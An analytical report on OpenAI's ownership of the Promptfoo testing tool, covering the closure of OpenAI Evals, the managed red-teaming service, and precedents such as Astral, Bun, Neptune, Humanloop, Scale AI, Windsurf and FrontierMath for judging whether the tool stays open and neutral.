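Some evals take more work to rebuild by hand than others. The ticket example is easy because it needs only one prompt, the labelled file and a fixed check that the answer equals the label. A test graded by a model takes longer to check. OpenAI warns that tools, agents and custom connections may also need extra setup. The first Promptfoo run starts a new record, separate from the customer's old results.

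Customers also lose access to other companies' models that came with Evals. To compare GPT with Claude in Promptfoo, they generally need an account with Anthropic or with a cloud company that offers Claude. In return, they can choose from many more models.

OpenAI hasn't explained in detail why it closed Evals. A developer on OpenAI's forum thought that year's closures fit a pattern in which OpenAI was ending products hosted on its dashboard and moving the work into customers' own code. The developer saw one advantage in this, which was that OpenAI would have no hosted products left to withdraw later. There are exceptions to the pattern, such as the new hosted service for agents that OpenAI launched in September. But if OpenAI was mainly clearing out old dashboard products, its choice of Promptfoo is weak evidence of how it sees neutrality.

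### What the closure changes for Promptfoo

OpenAI now depends on Promptfoo for model testing tools, which it used to provide itself. It often retires models and wants customers to test a replacement before they switch. On 11 December 2026, for example, it is due to shut down GPT-5, o3 and four related models. A company that uses GPT-5 to sort support tickets needs to know whether GPT-6.1 Sol sorts them as well. If Promptfoo worked badly, customers might delay the move or try Claude.

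This gives OpenAI a stronger reason to maintain the tool than it had in March, but mostly for ordinary evals of OpenAI's own models. Customers who came from Evals to test GPT would hardly notice if support for Gemini fell behind, though those who used Evals to compare different companies' models would.

The December shutdown of GPT-5 will also show how well Promptfoo is maintained. Anyone whose installed version still uses GPT-5 as the default grader will get errors after 11 December unless they update Promptfoo or specify another model. GPT-4.1, which Promptfoo recommends for generating red-team tests, is due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

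The closure of Evals also widens Promptfoo's reach. OpenAI now refers developers to Promptfoo in its official documentation, and its migration guide recommends a Promptfoo plugin for Codex that can write and maintain test files. OpenAI has not published how many customers used Evals or how many of them moved to Promptfoo.

Those newcomers are likely to have an OpenAI key, so by default an OpenAI model will grade the answers in their tests. This could bias the results of those who later add Claude to the file, though it won't matter to the many who never compare models from different companies.

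### OpenAI Red Teaming

OpenAI offers enterprise customers a managed service, OpenAI Red Teaming, for testing their AI applications and agents. On the page for this service, it recommends Promptfoo for open-source red teaming. It says the managed version suits companies that need more coordination, review and reporting than a program on one person's machine can provide.

OpenAI doesn't say there whether the managed product runs on Promptfoo's code. It probably does, at least in part, since OpenAI bought the company for this kind of testing and presents the two side by side. The MIT licence would allow it. No launch date is apparent either, and OpenAI's developer changelog has no entry for the product between June and 5 November.

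Customers of the managed product may submit only code and other assets that they own or are expressly authorised to test. They also need OpenAI's written permission to look for vulnerabilities in open-source or other third-party code. The open-source program does not have these restrictions, which are common in security testing because an unauthorised test can amount to an attack.

The restriction could still affect a bank that built its own agent from several companies' software, such as an open-source library and a Claude model. OpenAI doesn't explain how the rule applies to such an agent, or whether the service treats agents built on rival models the same as those built on OpenAI's. The MIT licence doesn't require OpenAI's permission for any test, but the bank would still have to follow Anthropic's terms.

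### Frontier and the features that cost money

OpenAI has not published a launch date for the security tests and test records it promised in March, or announced that they are available. They don't appear in its changelog, but that covers OpenAI's developer services and might not include a Frontier feature.

On 30 October, OpenAI added a related protection to its separate service for agents. Developers can have a model approve or refuse an agent's requests to use tools while the agent is working. A Hacker News reader had asked in March whether Promptfoo would start blocking forbidden actions in this way. OpenAI didn't mention Promptfoo when it released the feature.

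Four products now overlap, or will when Frontier's tests arrive. The details of the paid platform come from Sacra.

| Product | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo, free edition | every evaluation feature and provider connection; red teaming up to a monthly limit | available |
| Promptfoo's paid platform | shared dashboards, access controls, single sign-on, compliance reports, on-premises installation, support | still listed in autumn 2026 |
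| OpenAI Red Teaming | a managed service with more coordination, review and reporting | available to enterprise customers |
| Frontier | built-in security tests and test records | promised in March 2026 |

OpenAI hasn't published a feature list or price for OpenAI Red Teaming, so outsiders can't tell which attacks or graders, if any, exist only there. The stated differences are in how teams organise their work, much like those between Promptfoo's free and paid editions before the sale. In 2025 the paid features included regrading an old scan under new rules and keeping an audit log of changes to teams and users. So far there is no public case of OpenAI removing a feature from the free edition to sell it elsewhere.

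New features only in the managed service are harder to track. Users of the free edition could look for them by running both products on the same agent, but only if their company paid for the managed service.

### Promptfoo's paying customers

The founders promised in March that Promptfoo would work with its customers "to ensure continuity of service and support". The paid platform was still on the pricing page in September, and Cankurt still listed a commercial edition in November. Neither company seems to have announced plans to close the platform or move its customers to OpenAI Red Teaming or Frontier. No customers have publicly complained of lost support, though large companies rarely discuss such disputes openly.

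OpenAI has little reason to sell two similar red-teaming products to large companies for long. When it had two evaluation products, it closed its own and kept Promptfoo's. With red teaming, it could close Promptfoo's product and keep its own, since a managed service under OpenAI's name would be easier to sell alongside Frontier.

A bank that runs the on-premises edition would lose the most from such a change, because OpenAI hasn't offered OpenAI Red Teaming on-premises. When the bank renews its contract, it could ask for a minimum notice period, such as the 180 days Evals customers had, and a way to export its tests in a form it can run.

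## What happened to other tools tied to a model developer

OpenAI has owned Promptfoo for less than nine months, which is too short to show how it will treat the tool in the long run. Other tools that became tied to a model developer give some idea of what could happen. The open-source ones have stayed open so far, but two hosted services closed within about three months of telling customers they would. Competitors pulled back when a deal could expose their data or put their models in a rival's product.

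### Astral and Bun

On 19 March 2026, ten days after the Promptfoo announcement, OpenAI said it would buy Astral, which makes three open-source tools for the Python programming language. uv installs the libraries a program needs, Ruff flags likely mistakes in code, and ty checks that each part of a program receives the kind of data it expects. uv had more than 126 million downloads in the previous month, according to *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty* (Willison, 2026).

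OpenAI (2026) wrote that after closing the deal it "plans to support Astral's open source products". This commitment is weaker than its pledge on Promptfoo because OpenAI did not specify a licence. Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, promised in the company's announcement to "keep building in the open". Douglas Creager, an Astral engineer whom Willison quotes, said more frankly that nobody could guarantee how motives might change in later years, and that Astral used permissive licences so that the worst case would be "fork and move on".

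Astral has continued to publish all three tools. It released new versions of Ruff on 23 July (Westbrook, 2026, *Ruff v0.16.0*) and uv on 28 July (Astral, 2026, *Release 0.12.0*). On 1 December it released ty 1.0 and recommended it to all users. Marsh (2026) wrote in *ty 1.0* that ty is now the default type checker at OpenAI, so OpenAI's own engineers would suffer if the tool declined. Neither company seems to have published a closing date for the sale, but Marsh describes OpenAI's move to ty as having happened "internally", so the sale has very probably closed.

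Willison warned that OpenAI could use its ownership of uv as leverage against Anthropic. There is no public sign of this. In October, Astral began to connect uv and ty more closely, but Sklenka (2026) wrote in *Bringing uv and ty together* that each tool should remain "individually usable, useful, and interoperable with the rest of the ecosystem". The future of pyx, Astral's commercial package registry for organisations, is less certain. Astral had introduced it in August 2025, but Willison noticed that neither company's announcement mentioned it.

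Anthropic bought Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, in December 2025. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and its competitor OpenCode both depend on Bun. Bun's developers promised that it would stay under the MIT licence, that the same team would develop it in public, and that they would "ship faster". Anthropic repeated the licence promise in its own announcement.

The licence promise appears to have held, but the promise about speed did not last through the summer. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved the program from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun (2026) disclosed that he did much of the work with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that the move took 11 days and $165,000 of model use. Bun then published no stable version between 12 May and 20 August, a gap of 100 days.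 The longest earlier gap that Lockwood found was six weeks, in 2022.

Users complained about the silence and about the dates Sumner gave and missed. Sumner had first said that version 1.4 would ship on 7 July, according to Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Lockwood also found that the number of changes proposed by Bun's own bot and not yet accepted or rejected rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days.

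Anthropic's Claude Code began using the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, about nine weeks before the stable release. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by searching the files on his own machine. Bun also offered a public test build, but cautious companies normally wait for a stable version. Bun (2026) said the stable release, version 1.4, fixed more than 2,900 issues and passed 1,517 more of the tests written for Node.js, the program Bun aims to replace.

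Something similar could happen to Promptfoo without anyone breaking the licence pledge. So far, Promptfoo has gone at most 17 days between versions, much less than Bun. But OpenAI has more reason than Anthropic had to hold features back. It sells products that overlap with the free Promptfoo, whereas Bun had no revenue when Anthropic bought it, so Anthropic had no paid edition to protect.

### Neptune and Humanloop

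Neptune recorded measurements during AI model training so that researchers could compare runs and find faults. Its customers included OpenAI, Samsung, Roche and HP, according to TechInformed, which also relays a report that OpenAI bought the company for just under $400 million in stock. OpenAI wanted the technology for its own research, so Neptune told customers when the deal became public that its standalone services would end.

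Neptune gave users of its hosted service a three-month transition period that ended on 5 March 2026. The service closed at noon UTC on 6 March, three days before OpenAI announced the Promptfoo deal. After that, customers could not log in or export anything, according to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*.

Neptune's customers had three months to move, but some of the help came late. Neptune published a guide to moving to one alternative, Pluto, on 29 January and a guide to another, GoodSeed, on 17 February, which left teams 17 days to compare the two before the closure. Customers who ran Neptune on their own machines also lost their supplier, though the company offered them export tools, plus fixes and support until the end of service.

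Humanloop's work was closer to Promptfoo's, since it helped companies manage their prompts and evaluate AI applications. On 17 July 2025 it emailed customers that it was being acquired and would close its platform on 8 September, giving them 53 days' notice. BillinghamJ (2025) posted the email on Hacker News the same day, in *Tell HN*. Humanloop (2025) published a public notice on 13 August, 26 days before the closure. It stopped charging customers at the end of July and offered a guide to exporting their data, which would become permanently inaccessible when the platform closed.

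Humanloop called the deal "our acquisition", but Anthropic mainly hired its people. *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025) reports that all three founders and several engineers and researchers joined Anthropic, which did not technically acquire the company's assets or intellectual property. The legal form made little difference to customers, because once the people who ran the service had left, nobody had much reason to keep it open.

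Neptune and Humanloop do not seem to have promised to keep their services running. Promptfoo's paying customers are in a better position, since the founders promised continuity of service and OpenAI kept selling the platform for months after buying the company. They could also switch to the free program, whereas Neptune's and Humanloop's customers had no open-source version of the platform. Even so, a paying Promptfoo customer without a notice period in its contract could get much less notice than the 180 days OpenAI gave users of Evals.

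### Scale AI's customers

Scale AI supplied people to write and label the examples that companies use to train models. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of it and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Scale's other customers included Meta's competitors, and OODA Loop reported concern that Meta might see their AI work.

Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Verdict, citing Reuters, reported that Google had budgeted $200 million for Scale's work in 2025 and had begun talks with Scale's competitors. In 2024, Google accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue, or about 17%.

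OpenAI's response is harder to interpret. On 16 June, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said the company would keep working with Scale. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing the work out. A spokesperson said OpenAI had begun to do so before Meta's investment, and that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data. OpenAI also denied that it was worried about its secrets, so its departure is weaker evidence than Google's.

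Scale tried to reassure its customers by saying it would not share their confidential information with Meta, according to *OpenAI drops Scale AI as a data provider following Meta deal*. Outsiders could not easily check this. Some of Scale's competitors reported a rush of enquiries from model developers looking for "neutral" partners. In July Scale laid off hundreds of people. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* quotes an internal email attributing the cuts to "shifts in market demand" and the company's own overexpansion, so the lost customers may explain only part of them.

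Meta's shares in Scale AI carried no votes, according to *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (Nguyen, 2025), but Google still planned to stop using Scale. OpenAI, by contrast, owns all of Promptfoo. However, Scale had to see Google's data to label it, while Google's engineers can keep their data off Promptfoo's servers. Scale's experience is therefore mainly relevant to hosted red teaming. If OpenAI promises to keep data from hosted tests away from its model teams, Anthropic and Google may want proof.

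### Windsurf, Cursor and the supply of models

Windsurf, an AI coding editor, let programmers choose between models from several companies. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3 capacity it supplied to the editor. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*.

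Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also cited limited computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) noted at the time that Windsurf was still independent, as far as outsiders knew. The purchase then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and another AI company, Cognition, took over the rest, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

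OpenAI did much the same to Cursor in 2026, though with more notice. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, citing earlier violations by Elon Musk's companies.

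OpenAI then extended the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement adds protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Anthropic had kept Claude in Cursor throughout, and IDC (2026) suggested that its access to SpaceX's computing power might have been one reason. A supplier's response evidently depends on what else it wants from the new owner, so nobody could have predicted it from the purchase alone.

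Despite the disputes, Windsurf users could still call Claude Sonnet 4 with their own account keys, according to The American Bazaar, and Cursor users could have done the same with OpenAI's models. An ordinary Promptfoo eval works the same way. When a bank tests Claude with its own key, the bank is Anthropic's customer, and OpenAI pays nothing and needs no supply contract. To stop this, Anthropic would have to forbid its own customers from using a popular testing tool, and Claude would lose the chance to win their comparisons.

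Anthropic could still hinder Promptfoo in smaller ways. It could deny Promptfoo's staff early access to a new model, which would delay Promptfoo's support for it. It could also refuse to supply Claude for a managed OpenAI service that called the model through OpenAI's own account. Users of the free program would notice only the delay and might wrongly blame OpenAI for it.

### The FrontierMath dispute

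FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI developed to test AI models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25% on it, compared with less than 2% for earlier models, according to Fortune (2025). It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the FrontierMath benchmark from Epoch AI, and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set, which Epoch AI keeps back so that it can check scores independently. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out these terms. Epoch AI remained free to test any model and publish the results.

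The mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the link. One of Epoch AI's contractors complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. On another forum, a user posting as bruce pointed out that the holdout set did not yet exist in January 2025, so that safeguard was not in place when OpenAI announced the score.

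The dispute did not establish that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems or that the score was wrong. Epoch AI lost trust because it had kept quiet about who owned the test and who could see the answers. OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo has been public from the start, so readers of Promptfoo results can take it into account.

Access to the questions is a closer parallel. Anyone can read Promptfoo's public plugins, and any developer could train a model to resist the attacks they describe. But only OpenAI can see the code behind hosted inference. If it trained GPT models against those attacks, GPT agents would do better on Promptfoo's tests than on attacks from elsewhere, even with fair grading. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, and training a model to resist real attacks is also good. A bank can guard against a misleading score by keeping a holdout set, perhaps 50 hostile inputs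 that its staff wrote and never sent to Promptfoo's servers. If its GPT agent passed 99% of the hosted attacks but only 80% of the private ones, the 99% would be a poor guide to the agent's safety.

### Which cases resemble Promptfoo

Four features account for much of the difference between the cases.

| Case | Open code | Dependence on hosted services | Access to rivals' data | Reliance on rivals' cooperation |
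|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral's three tools | yes | low | little | low |
| Bun | yes | low | little | low |
| Neptune | no | high, except for self-hosted customers | records of customers' training runs | low |
| Humanloop | no | high | customers' prompts and test results | some, for access to models |
| Scale AI | no | high | details of the data rivals train on | high, because rivals were major customers |
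| Windsurf | no | high | answers from rivals' models | high, because rivals supplied models |
| FrontierMath | no | low | none apparent | some, to test new models |
| Promptfoo | yes | low for evals, high for red teaming | answers sent for hosted tests | low for evals with users' own keys |

Promptfoo's public program is most like Astral's tools and Bun. Users can keep and fork the code for all of them, and the owners rely on the tools too. That makes Astral's tools and Bun useful precedents for whether Promptfoo's code will stay open. But like Chromium and Visual Studio Code, they don't score their owners' products against competitors' products, so they provide almost no evidence about whether OpenAI will keep Promptfoo's comparisons fair.

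Hosted red teaming and the paid platform are more like Neptune and Humanloop, because customers depend on a service that the owner can shut down. But OpenAI bought Promptfoo partly to build a product for outside customers, whereas it wanted Neptune for its own researchers. This makes an abrupt closure less likely for Promptfoo. A forced move to OpenAI Red Teaming or Frontier seems more plausible.

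Windsurf's case is the least comparable to Promptfoo's for ordinary evals, because Windsurf depended on a contract with Anthropic to supply Claude, while Promptfoo's users mostly provide their own access to models.

These cases can't show how often owners keep such promises. Only Astral's and Bun's owners promised to keep a program open, and both have done so for a year or less. If owners kept only 22% of promises like these, they would keep two out of two about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). The two closures can't be used to estimate a rate either, because a service that carries on quietly after a purchase attracts little attention. All seven cases were chosen because they made news or resemble Promptfoo, so they are not a fair sample.

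The Bun and Astral cases are also recent. Redis kept its licence promise for more than five years before breaking it, and after nine months it would have looked as reliable as Astral does now. Under Dmitrenko's 18-month test for acquisitions, Bun's period runs until June 2027 and Astral's until at least September.
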